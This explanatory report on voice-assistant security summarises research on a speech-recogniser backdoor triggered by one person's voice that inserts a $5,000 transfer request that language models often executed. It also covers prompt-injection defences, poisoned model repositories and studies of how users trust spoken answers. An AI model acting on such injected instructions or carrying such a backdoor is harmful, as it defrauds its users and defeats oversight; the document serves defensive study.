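
Google presents the problem as ongoing. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a cycle in which the company collects new attacks, generates variations on them and retrains its defences. Because retraining takes time, Google first responds to an urgent threat by changing fixed rules about links, confirmations and which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, says attacks now succeed less often but gives no success rates.

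In October 2026 Google announced more protection against scams on Android. According to Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*, it will check links in the Messages app before the user taps them. These checks may help people who read a scam message themselves, but the announcement as reported does not cover links or questions in Gemini's spoken replies.

Users can avoid the notification attack by stopping Gemini from reading their notifications. According to The Hacker News, they can disconnect the Utilities app in Gemini's settings, or turn off the Google app's permission to read and reply to notifications in Android. Either change also removes the feature for people who rely on it while driving.

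## A speech recogniser altered to change one person's words

To hijack Gemini, an attacker had to send a message or invitation for the assistant to read. An attacker who tampers with a speech recogniser before anyone uses it can hijack an assistant later without sending it anything. In October 2026, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London showed how this could work. In *You Are the Trigger*, they trained speech models to change one chosen person's words while transcribing most other people normally.

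The altered models contained a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains a model to show only when a chosen trigger is present. Here the trigger was the person's ordinary voice.

### Why the voice makes a useful trigger

Most earlier audio backdoors required the attacker to add something to the sound while the victim was using the model. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) made Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, output chosen phrases when the audio contained certain everyday sounds. *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (2025) used a short click as the trigger. The backdoor in *Devil in the Room* was triggered by the echo of a particular room, so nobody had to play a sound, but the speaker had to be in that room.

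*Fake the Real*, by Ye, Mao and colleagues, is the closest earlier work. It also used a voice as the trigger, but the attacker had to run each recording through software that converted it into that voice. The attack by Krčo and colleagues needed only the target's natural speech.

Defenders can also try to remove an added sound. *Hidden in Plain Sound* partly blocked its own attack by filtering out everything except speech. The same filter would keep the target's voice, because the assistant needs it to understand the request.

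### Training the recogniser in two stages

A good speech recogniser produces the same transcript for the same words, whoever says them. But its internal activity can still contain information about the speaker, which the attack uses.

In the first stage, Krčo and colleagues gave a model extra training on audiobook recordings by 251 people, teaching it to identify the speaker as well as transcribe the words. In the second stage, they paired recordings of the target with false transcripts and recordings of other people with normal ones, so the model learned to mistranscribe only the target's speech.

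The researchers' main target was the actor Judi Dench, whose recordings came from a public collection of celebrity speech. They used two minutes of her real voice and 18 minutes of imitation speech from a voice-cloning program. With the two real minutes alone, success on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 72.6%. All the tests used real recordings of Dench from sessions kept out of training.

When the false transcript was fixed, the attack worked about as often without the first stage, but the model then made more mistakes with other people's speech. The first stage mattered much more when the false transcript depended on what Dench had said.

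### Replacing the transcript

In the simplest version, the model replaced whatever Dench said with "I am hacked". The table shows the share of her recordings that each model replaced, averaged over three training runs. The false alarms are recordings of other celebrities that the model replaced with the same phrase.

| Model | Success rate | Standard deviation between runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
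| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 14.3 points | 1.7% |
| Parakeet, from NVIDIA | 97.0% | 1.3 points | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 13.7 points | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 5.4 points | 3.8% |

Whisper-medium's results varied widely between runs. With three runs, an average of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 14.3 points imply that one run scored about 74% and the other two at least 97%. An attacker could train several versions and keep the best one.

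Whisper and Parakeet are speech recognisers of the kind used in two-stage systems, while the Qwen models are audio language models. The Qwen models were much less selective than the recognisers. On one standard set of recordings of other people, the smaller Qwen model wrote "I am hacked" for 26% of clips and the larger one for 19%. Anyone who tested either model on those recordings would quickly find the backdoor.

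Dench was also an unusually good target. Krčo and colleagues repeated the attack on Whisper-medium with the voices of Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling, and average success rates ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. For these four people, the attack averaged 87% on the larger version of Whisper but only 18% to 32% on four audio language models. It is therefore a more serious threat to speech recognisers than to audio language models, at least for now.

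Some people who sounded like the target also triggered the backdoor. Whisper-medium produced the false phrase for 10.9% of recordings from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to Watts's. When Sheen was the target, almost nobody else triggered the backdoor on any version of Whisper.

The success rate for Dench fell only to 81.4% with background noise and 83.5% with moderate echo. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. A spread that wide means the backdoor worked almost every time after one training run and almost never after another.

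### Reversing the meaning

Dench would probably notice if every transcript read "I am hacked". Krčo and colleagues therefore tried a less obvious change, making Whisper-medium keep most of her words but add or remove a "not". For example, "I didn't agree" would become "I did agree".

The model now had to recognise Dench, find the right place in her sentence and change it while keeping the sentence grammatical, which is harder than repeating a fixed phrase. It succeeded on 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible. An untampered model made the same change by mistake in 3.4%. Without the first stage of training, the success rate was only 12.6%.

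A reversed sentence may look normal to someone reading the transcript. But this version of the attack did more damage to the recogniser's ordinary performance, so a developer would be more likely to notice a problem with the model.

### Adding a bank transfer

The most serious test passed the altered recogniser's transcript to a language model with access to a simulated bank. The recogniser transcribed an ordinary remark in Dench's recording, then added a request to transfer $5,000. The model received the whole transcript as the user's message, and the researchers checked automatically whether it made the transfer.

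The paper's abstract and detailed results give somewhat different figures for this test. The abstract says the instruction entered 96.9% of the target's transcripts and that language models carried it out in up to 87.5% of cases. The detailed results give 93.2% for transcripts from Whisper-medium and 77.4% for those from the smaller Qwen model, which the researchers also used as a recogniser. The next table, also from the detailed results, shows how often each language model then made the transfer.

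| Language model | With Whisper's transcripts | With Qwen's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

These percentages cover only transcripts that already contained the instruction, with at most 32 from each training run. Estimating how often one of Dench's remarks would lead to a transfer therefore requires multiplying the two rates. The result is about 77% for Whisper and Opus (0.932 × 0.823) and about 45% for Whisper and Haiku.

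Even the lower rate could be enough for a thief, who needs only one transfer to go through. If each remark had an independent 45% chance of causing a transfer, five remarks would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one. But the attempts might not be independent, because a language model that refuses one request may refuse similar ones.

The result for GPT-4o with Whisper is especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of 41 points between runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures may not describe current models. The attack ran in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from real accounts, so it did not have to get past a bank's fraud checks.

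### What the user and the language model can see

Little in the language model's input marked the request as suspicious. The instruction arrived in the transcript of the user's own speech, whereas in a prompt injection a developer can at least label the material containing the instruction as coming from someone else. According to Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026), the request seemed to come "straight from the user". Training a model to give outsiders' instructions less authority would not help, because the model would treat this one as the user's.

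Dench would hear nothing odd while she was speaking, because the attack added no sound. If the assistant showed its transcript on a screen, she could see a sentence she had never said. Someone using a smart speaker would have to rely on the spoken reply. That reply might well mention the transfer, since the attacker had altered only the recogniser and had done nothing to make the language model conceal it, but the money could be gone by then. Krčo and colleagues measured only whether the transfer went through, not what the assistant would have told the user.

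A developer who read the transcript would see a request for $5,000 and might block it as suspicious. But the transcript records only words, so it would not show that the recogniser had invented the request or that Dench's voice had triggered it. To find that out, the developer would have to listen to the recording or compare the transcript with one from another recogniser. A developer who sorted the transcripts by customer might also notice that one person's requests kept ending the same way.

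An altered recogniser weakens one advantage of two-stage systems, the ability to inspect the transcript before the assistant acts. That inspection is reliable only if the transcript matches what the user said.

### Worse transcription as a warning sign

The backdoor made Whisper-medium worse at transcribing other people. The table shows how the "I am hacked" backdoor changed the word error rate on three standard sets of recordings. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken.

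| Recordings | Original Whisper-medium | Altered Whisper-medium |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FLEURS | 6.7% | 13.2% |
| VoxPopuli | 12.5% | 16.2% |

The error rate on FLEURS almost doubled, which should worry a developer who has the original model for comparison. But someone who tested only on LibriSpeech might dismiss the small difference. The attacker had used LibriSpeech in training, so the altered model had already been trained on that kind of recording. Parakeet's error rate rose by less than 1.6 percentage points on all three sets, so the lack of a large increase does not prove that a model is safe.

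Testing a model on many voices other than the target's would probably not reveal the false transcripts, because the backdoor is supposed to stay inactive for them. An organisation could instead test the model on recordings of the people most likely to be targets, such as its chief executive. This would quickly expose a backdoor that worked nine times out of ten, if the recordings included the actual target.

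### Retraining the model

Help Net Security recommends further training on clean recordings for any speech model from an outside source. Krčo and colleagues tested this defence on backdoors targeting Patel and Watts, using either VoxPopuli or celebrity recordings with or without the target's voice. The table shows how often the backdoors worked before and after this training.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After celebrity recordings without the target | After celebrity recordings with the target |
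|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Retraining removed the Whisper backdoors almost completely, even when the recordings did not include the target. A developer who adapted Whisper for medical dictation or a regional accent might therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there.

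On Qwen, only recordings of the target reliably removed the backdoor, but a developer would not normally know whose voice to include. Two targets are too few to show why Watts's backdoor survived better than Patel's.

The attackers in this study also did not try to design a backdoor that would survive retraining. Customising a model can even activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, BadBone, which stayed inactive in an image model until the victim customised the model, then worked in close to 99% of tests. BadBone used a lighter form of customisation and did not involve speech, so it does not show that the Whisper defence would fail, but it is a reason not to treat customisation as a general defence against backdoors.

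Removing a backdoor can also leave a recogniser too inaccurate for most people to want to use. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers to change a single word, for example from "denied" to "allowed", when a brief noise overlapped it. The attack worked 89.3% of the time on average. Defences adapted from other kinds of AI model reduced this to 29.1%, but raised the word error rate on normal speech from 21.5% to 45.0%.

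### Disguising the voice

If the trigger is a particular voice, an assistant could change how the user sounds before passing the speech to the recogniser. Krčo and colleagues tried two methods. One altered the frequencies that make a voice distinctive but kept the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The other transcribed the words and produced a new recording in a different voice.

Both disguises worked well at first. Altering the frequencies reduced the Whisper-medium backdoor's success rate to 7.3% for Patel and 3.4% for Watts, and the new voice reduced it to zero for both. The researchers then simulated an attacker who expected the disguise and included disguised recordings of the target in the training data. The success rate rose to 53–99% on Whisper-medium and 84–97% on Qwen.

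Surprisingly, a recogniser could still pick out someone whose voice had been replaced. The model might have found traces of the original voice, or it might have learned to respond to disguised speech in general. The researchers do not report how often other people's disguised speech triggered the adapted backdoor, so their results do not show which explanation is right. If all disguised speech triggered it, the backdoor would no longer single out one person, but the disguise would still not protect the target.

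### How an attacker could get access

The attacker has to alter the model and then get the target to speak to it. Krčo and colleagues suggest the attacker could be a malicious insider, or someone who compromises the model's supplier or a later stage of its training. For an assistant from Apple, Google or Amazon, this would probably mean breaking into the company or working there, which most criminals can't do.

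A smaller company that builds its own voice assistant is easier to attack, because it may use a model that a stranger has adapted. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosts more than two million of them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 (22.1%) named in public code. In the common ways developers used the models, the researchers found no sign that anyone checked where a model came from.

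That is good evidence that a tampered model could find users, but it does not show that thousands of developers are running backdoors. The database also flags models stored in a file format that could run harmful code. One of the flagged models is a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads.

Criminals have already used Hugging Face to spread malware. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described a copy of an OpenAI model's page that installed a password-stealing program. The page showed about 244,000 downloads, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the attackers had almost certainly inflated the number. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more samples of real malware.

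A case from November 2026 came closer to changing a model's replies to its user. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that a researcher, Düzgün, examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In one campaign, the attackers added a hidden instruction to those supplied with a language model, without changing its weights. The instruction made the model begin every reply with a command that would install spyware if the user ran it.

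None of these cases involved a speech recogniser that changed people's words. Hugging Face itself suffered a break-in in July 2026, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack, because a backdoor in a model's weights is much harder to find than a malicious program.

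But most criminals have little reason to do this. A password stealer can make money from anyone who runs it, whereas a backdoor for one voice is useless until that person speaks to the altered model. The attack makes more sense for someone who already knows who will use the system, such as a contractor adapting a recogniser for a company whose chief executive has given recorded interviews. The contractor would have access to the model and could easily find two minutes of the executive's speech.

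Help Net Security advises companies to confirm payments through another channel. A spoken confirmation would go through the same altered recogniser, which could turn the executive's "no" into a "yes". Krčo and colleagues did not test this, but approving the payment on a separate screen would avoid the problem.

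## Do people believe and check what an assistant tells them?

A user who doubts a false answer from a hijacked assistant may check it, but even a user who finds a mistake may not suspect an attack. Researchers have run several experiments on whether people believe spoken answers. They have studied whether people check answers mostly with typed chatbots, and have hardly studied whether people suspect an attack.

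### Spoken and written answers

The most direct evidence on belief comes from *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024), which reports two experiments with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read answers from a fictional search engine or hear the same words in the voice of Amazon's Alexa. The search engine showed only one result per question because a smart speaker usually gives only one answer.

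Each participant received six answers, on subjects such as e-cigarettes, the number of bones in the body and what to do if you meet a wolf. Three were accurate and three contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. The researchers attributed each answer to a public authority or broadcaster, attributed it to a less reputable site such as a lifestyle magazine, or gave no source. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7.

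| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of written answers | 5.44 | 5.54 |
| Average rating of spoken answers | 5.66 | 5.75 |
| Points a written answer lost if it was false | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Points a spoken answer lost if it was false | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Speech raised the average rating by about a fifth of a point, a small effect relative to how much people's ratings varied (0.26 and 0.25 standard deviations). A randomly chosen listener would have given a higher average rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if speech made no difference.

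For accurate answers, the difference in credibility between speech and text was not statistically significant in either experiment. Most of the advantage of speech came from false answers, which lost less credibility when people heard them than when they read them. This is a security concern because listeners were worse than readers at telling true answers from false ones.

But readers also rated false answers highly, giving them an average of about 5.2 out of 7, compared with about 5.5 from listeners. Showing a hijacked assistant's answer as text would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

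Crediting a less reputable source lowered ratings by a similar amount in speech and text. In both experiments, listeners rated an answer with no source about as highly as one from a reputable source, so an attacker may not need to invent a source to make a listener believe a false statement. Written answers with no source were rated about 0.3 points lower than those from a reputable source in the first experiment, but there was almost no difference in the second, so the contrast between speech and text did not replicate.

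Gaiser and Utz also asked participants to rate the smart speaker or search engine overall. The speaker scored higher in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second.

These experiments may understate the problem at home. Participants listened to recordings and had nothing else to do, whereas people often talk to a smart speaker while cooking or tidying up. Gaiser and Utz suspect that such listeners would be even less critical.

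Gaiser continued this work in her doctoral dissertation, which she defended in March 2026. According to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary by her institute, IWM, she found that people like the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question the answers. She suggests interactive functions for checking an answer, but warns that they help only people who use them instead of accepting the first reply.

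### Why speech might be more convincing

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might believe a spoken answer without checking it. Listeners cannot reread the answer, voice assistants often leave out their sources, and people may trust a voice as they would trust another person.

Utz, in *Hearing or Reading*, gives the example of an answer about appendicitis that contradicts itself. It lists the most common symptoms, followed by the claim that about 80% of patients do not have them. A listener has to remember the first sentence to notice this, whereas a reader can look back at it.

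Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested several possible explanations in two experiments with 1,222 people in total, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Participants heard information from a voice assistant, watched a chatbot type it out, or read it on a static encyclopedia page. The content was the same in all three conditions, and half the topics contained factual errors or contradictions.

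In both experiments, people found the voice assistant more credible than the static encyclopedia page and were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information when they listened to the assistant. In the first experiment, people who read the typed chatbot's answers judged accuracy about as well as encyclopedia readers and better than listeners. In the second, they did worse than encyclopedia readers and about as badly as listeners. Removing the names Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia for some participants in the second experiment made no difference.

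Listeners told Anderl and colleagues that the information was slightly harder to follow, as one would expect if they could not reread it. People tend to believe information less when it is hard to follow, so this should have made the voice less convincing. Participants reported about the same mental effort in every condition. This is evidence against the idea that listeners thought less, although people may not judge their own effort well.

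The feeling of dealing with an intelligent being fitted the results better. In the first experiment, people rated this feeling on a scale from 1 to 7, and the voice scored 3.41, the chatbot 3.72 and the encyclopedia 2.49. People who reported more of this feeling also found the information more credible. But typed conversation produced the feeling at least as strongly as the voice did, so the cause may be conversation in general. The link between the feeling and credibility is a correlation, because the researchers measured the feeling at the end and did not vary it directly.

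*Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023) describes experiments by Shwetha Mariadassou, Chris Bechler and Jonathan Levav that test more directly what happens when information disappears. Participants received recommendations for products such as brownies, blenders and beer, and they followed spoken recommendations more often than written ones, even when a computer generated the voice. The effect was small but consistent. When the written words vanished soon after they appeared, people followed the advice as often as when they heard it.

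That suggests spoken advice persuades partly because it does not last. The researchers think people feel an urge to act on information that is about to disappear, which is different from failing to spot an error. Choosing a beer is also different from believing a false health claim. The messages were short and people decided at once, so the effect might not hold for longer messages or delayed decisions. But an attacker's request to open a link or say "yes" could well be short and call for an immediate response.

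Missing sources explain the extra belief less well. Gaiser and Utz varied the source directly and found that removing it did not make listeners more cautious, but it also did not make a spoken answer clearly more credible than one from a reputable source.

### Accent, familiarity and personality

A voice's accent can also affect how well people tell true statements from false ones. In an experiment, 199 American students heard true and false statements in synthetic American or British voices. They rated the true statements 12 points out of 100 more accurate than the false ones when the accent was American, but only 8 points more accurate when it was British. Participants who used voice assistants at least monthly rated the voices about four points more trustworthy than the others did, but did not rate the information as significantly more accurate. Familiarity with assistants therefore does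 not necessarily make people believe a particular answer.

People can also resist what a voice tells them. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology, researchers there and at Penn State University played COVID-19 misinformation to 401 people through voice assistants with different personalities. Afterwards, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said they would get the vaccine. Among unvaccinated participants whose assistant had a personality like their own, half said they would.

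The researchers had expected a similar personality to make the misinformation more persuasive. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people listened more carefully to a voice like their own and so noticed it was trying to persuade them. The group was small, and Sundar says other researchers should replicate the unexpected result before anyone applies it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more appealing voice always makes people more gullible.

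### When the reply includes a link

Many assistants can show text, pictures or links alongside a spoken reply. In *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses*, Kang and Rau (2025) tested seven combinations of these on 100 children aged 6 to 11, 100 adults aged 22 to 59 and 100 adults aged 66 to 79. A hidden researcher controlled the assistant, which is a common way to test a design before building it.

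The younger adults generally trusted every form of reply. The older adults trusted text and pictures more than links, which they associated with online scams. Children also distrusted links, largely because their parents had warned them, and trusted a reply even less when it combined a link with text.

This suggests that older people are not always the easiest to deceive. The most trusting group covered most people of working age, who are also the most likely to receive a fake request from a manager or a link to a copied company login page. But the experiment measured trust, not whether people would open a phishing link, and a person who distrusts links in general can still tap one that seems urgent.

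### Who checks, and when

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Someone may doubt an assistant but follow its advice to save time, or trust it but still check an important answer. Ratings of spoken answers therefore cannot show how many people would check them. The main experiments on checking used typed chatbots, whose users already have a screen and keyboard.

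In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was right half the time. Participants could check the answers using a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People tended to check either everything or nothing. 82 participants opened at least one ordinary web page, not counting chatbots and AI summaries, for each of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. Those who already trusted chatbots checked less. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people checked, so its wrong answers apparently gave them little reason to be suspicious.

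Checking the chatbot's answers did not reliably help either. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more web pages were not measurably more accurate. This may be because the researchers had taken the wrong answers from common misleading search results. People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate across all the questions combined, but it was unclear whether this held when the first chatbot was wrong.

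Some participants had a warmer chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. It roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer, although the margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly four times the odds. It had no measurable effect on whether people checked. Yazan and colleagues tested only text, but many voice assistants also speak in a friendly way, so a similar experiment with speech would be worth running.

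The experiment probably encouraged more checking than usual, because participants had a search button under every answer and were paid a small reward for accuracy. Someone talking to a smart speaker would have to find a phone and type the question again to check an answer.

### Sources and explanations

An assistant could make checking easier by giving its sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They had 308 people answer difficult questions using written answers from a fictional model called Theta, and varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

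Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers but reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

It is unclear how much of this applies to speech. Kim and colleagues gave people links they could click, while a voice assistant might only say the name of a website. Listeners may also miss a contradiction that readers would catch, as in Utz's appendicitis example. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* adds that citations can increase trust even when the source gives weak support for the claim, so people could trust a hijacked assistant more if it named a source, even the wrong one.

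### When the assistant defends its own errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a situation in which asking the assistant whether it was sure would not help users check a doubtful answer. (This is a different team from the one that attacked the Doubao phone.) They gave 77 people, recruited from two universities, a text chatbot instructed to include plausible errors and to justify them if anyone asked.

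Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, such as false admission prices. They counted how many of them appeared in each person's finished work. For the survival task, they compared the rankings each person made with and without the chatbot's help.

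People who adopted more errors in the travel task tended to copy whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute. Those who adopted fewer copied less and often edited what they had pasted. In the article and travel tasks, participants who read carefully at the start also relied less on the errors. Some heavily reliant participants in the survival task paused and seemed to have doubts, but they checked by questioning the chatbot that had made the mistake, and then accepted its answer.

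The researchers meant the errors to resemble ordinary mistakes, outdated facts and the results of prompt injection. These can look the same to users, so the experiment is reasonable evidence of how people respond to false answers from a hijacked chatbot. But no third party attacked the chatbot during the test, and it did not send out data or take other actions. Participants had only 15 minutes for each task. The researchers told them to use the chatbot and warned that they might be paid less if they did not take the work seriously. These conditions may have made them more willing to accept its answers than people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

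A voice assistant would also give its maker fewer signs that someone was relying on it too much, because listeners do not copy, paste or scroll.

### Trust after a failure

People lose confidence in a voice assistant when they notice it has failed. For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 users and collected 199 examples of failures from 107 others. They then asked 268 people to imagine failures of 12 kinds and rate their confidence in the assistant from 0 to 100 after each one.

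| Type of failure | Confidence that it can respond accurately | Confidence that it will not harm users |
|---|---|---|
| Starting late, at the wrong time or not at all | 49.9 | 67.7 |
| Capturing the user's words incorrectly | 44.8 | 61.4 |
| Misunderstanding the request | 50.2 | 65.0 |
| Giving false information or no response | 43.6 | 57.3 |

Of the 12 kinds of failure, false information left people least confident that the assistant would not harm them, at 53.6. They were much more forgiving of failures caused by ambiguous requests, and the interviews suggest that users often blamed themselves for these. After a failure, people in a smaller survey still trusted an assistant most to play music, less to text a colleague and least to transfer money.

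The ratings compare one failure with another, and do not show how far each lowered people's trust from its starting point. Participants were also imagining most of the failures. The interviews give a better idea of how people react after a failure. Users often briefly stopped asking the assistant to do the task it had got wrong. They regained trust by using it for simple things such as music, then went back to using it as before.

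This is sensible after an ordinary fault but could be a mistake after an attack. Even if the assistant handles a request for music correctly, a harmful message may still be in the inbox or a false fact may still be in the assistant's memory.

An assistant can still persuade people after repeated errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants tried to persuade participants of true or false claims, and participants learned from feedback how reliable their assistant was. The unhelpful assistant became less persuasive as participants gained experience with it, but on the final trial it still persuaded them 61% of the time, significantly more often than chance. People using a voice assistant at home seldom get such prompt feedback, so they may take much longer to notice that it is unreliable.

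### People who cannot easily look at the answer

Advice to check the screen assumes that the user can see it. Many blind and low-vision people get information from a device mainly through speech, so they may have nothing else to check a false spoken answer against.

*I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on this problem. In one case, when blind and low-vision people believed an image recogniser's answer, they were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. When a description of a photograph was wrong and the stakes were low, users often blamed their own photograph. Some people with visual impairments said they would put a navigation aid away if it made an error, without deciding whether the aid was at fault.

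Blind users can check a system by testing it on something they already know, using another sense, asking a sighted person or trying a second app. These checks take time or depend on somebody else, and if the second app gives a different answer, the user still doesn't know which one is right.

How much people check depends on the task. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people who ask AI systems about images, found that participants were relatively cautious when an app told them where something was. They often compared descriptions from several apps when accuracy mattered. They checked less when an app read text aloud, and one person trusted it to read packaging because "the app would not invent information". But for medicine labels, test dates and medical reports, participants preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools.

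That caution about important documents is encouraging, but the trust in text reading could be a weakness. An app that seems only to read a label can still misread it, and an attacker who hijacks the assistant could change what it reads out. Asking a second assistant might not help if both process the same malicious text. A sighted person reading the original label would be a more independent check.

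People can also use touch to check what an assistant tells them. Liu, Dua and their colleagues built TouchingSpace, a map that people explore with one finger on a laptop's trackpad. It hums as the finger approaches a place and vibrates when the finger reaches it. Users can also ask a spoken assistant about the place. In the researchers' test, 14 blind and low-vision adults used the map to check what the assistant said about where things were.

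In a separate test before the study, the assistant's answers matched the map data for 83% of 393 questions, and for at least 95% of those about direction and distance. So there were errors for people to catch, but fewer of the kind they could check by touch. If somebody had tampered with the map data, the trackpad and the assistant could both have been wrong in the same way.

Blind people can also access a written reply with a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a display. A screen reader might have revealed the hidden question in the attack on Gemini's spoken replies, but only if the user went back over the screen before answering.

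### Drivers

Drivers can usually see a screen but should not be reading it, so spoken replies are useful in a car but hard to check. Baughan and colleagues collected a few examples from drivers, including one who asked for directions to a national park and waited so long that they had to ask again. They also mention earlier research in homes and cars, which found that assistants misheard people, misunderstood commands and lost their connections. People sometimes gave up on the assistant altogether.

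In another example from their collection, a user at home asked when a restaurant closed, heard "1am" and drove there, but it had closed at 11:30pm. The answer sounded plausible, so the user discovered the mistake only on arriving.

A driver who hears a fake message from a manager could often protect themselves by waiting to read the original after parking. Waiting would also be a good defence against a link that the driver has to tap, but it would not help if the assistant asked a misleading question and the driver answered immediately. None of the experiments on belief or checking tested people while they were driving, so it is unclear whether drivers doubt spoken answers less than other listeners do or are just less able to check them.

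### Noticing an error without suspecting an attack

Even people who recognise that an assistant is unreliable may not know why. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants could tell how often their assistant was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it was wrong at 3.0 for the helpful assistant, 4.6 for one that was sometimes helpful and 5.6 for the unhelpful one. But when the researchers asked whether the assistant had made mistakes or had been instructed to argue for a wrong answer, participants gave the two explanations very similar ratings.

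Someone who suspects the assistant has made a mistake might repeat the question or find the answer elsewhere. If they suspect an attack, they might also stop using the assistant, check whether it has sent anything out and look for a malicious message.

*Beware EviLLM* (2026) comes closer to testing people with a hijacked assistant, although it used text and programming tasks. Participants wrote code with help from ChatGPT, and the researchers either altered the custom instructions that ChatGPT follows in every conversation or used a malicious browser plugin to change code as people copied and pasted it. The researchers checked the finished code for security flaws and asked participants how helpful ChatGPT had been and whether they had considered that its answers might contain errors or malicious material.

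This tests more than an ordinary credibility rating can, because people had a job to do and the harm could end up in their own work. But programmers can inspect and run code before using it, while a person who hears a false account of a meeting has no similar way to check it.

There appears to be no equivalent experiment with a voice assistant. In the studies of spoken answers, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and nobody hijacked the assistant while participants were using it. The tests of real attacks on the Doubao phone and on Alexa in people's homes recorded what participants noticed, but not how many would believe and act on a false answer from a hijacked assistant.

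*AI Watchdog* (2026) suggests a way to separate these reactions. Participants talked to a chatbot that gave 28 replies, 10 of which contained scripted attempts to manipulate them. The researchers recorded whether participants flagged a manipulative reply and, separately, whether they made the choice it was pushing them towards. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how much manipulation they thought there had been.

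Researchers could use the same approach in a voice experiment, with false answers, links and requests for confirmation, and also record whether people checked anything. They would still need to avoid making participants unusually suspicious. People who see a button for reporting manipulation learn that manipulation is possible, which most users have no reason to think about when they ask for a summary of a meeting.

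## Which safeguards stop which attacks

People often mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, so the assistant and the companies that build it have to provide most of the protection. How much inconvenience from safeguards is worth accepting depends partly on which attacks criminals already use.

### Abuse outside research

In the clearest confirmed abuse of voice assistants, a user asks Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant to call a company's helpline, and the assistant dials a scammer. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Amplifies BBB Warning About Using Smartphones, Devices to Look Up* (2023), scammers get fake customer service numbers to the top of the search results, and the assistant picks them from there. HotHardware's *Heads-Up* adds that scammers pay for adverts to reach the top.

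MyCalgary's *Use Caution When Asking for Auto Dial from Your Smart Device* describes a woman who wanted to change her seat on a flight and reached someone who tried to make her pay $400 in prepaid gift cards. Another person asked Siri to call his printer's support line and got a fake one. Like the Wikipedia editors who targeted Burger King's advert, these scammers changed what the assistant found rather than hiding instructions.

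Companies have also used inaudible sound to track people for advertising, without giving an assistant any commands. *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* (Kingsley, 2026) describes high-pitched signals that let a phone app record which television programme was on or which shop its owner had entered. In 2017 researchers found 234 Android apps that listened for these signals.

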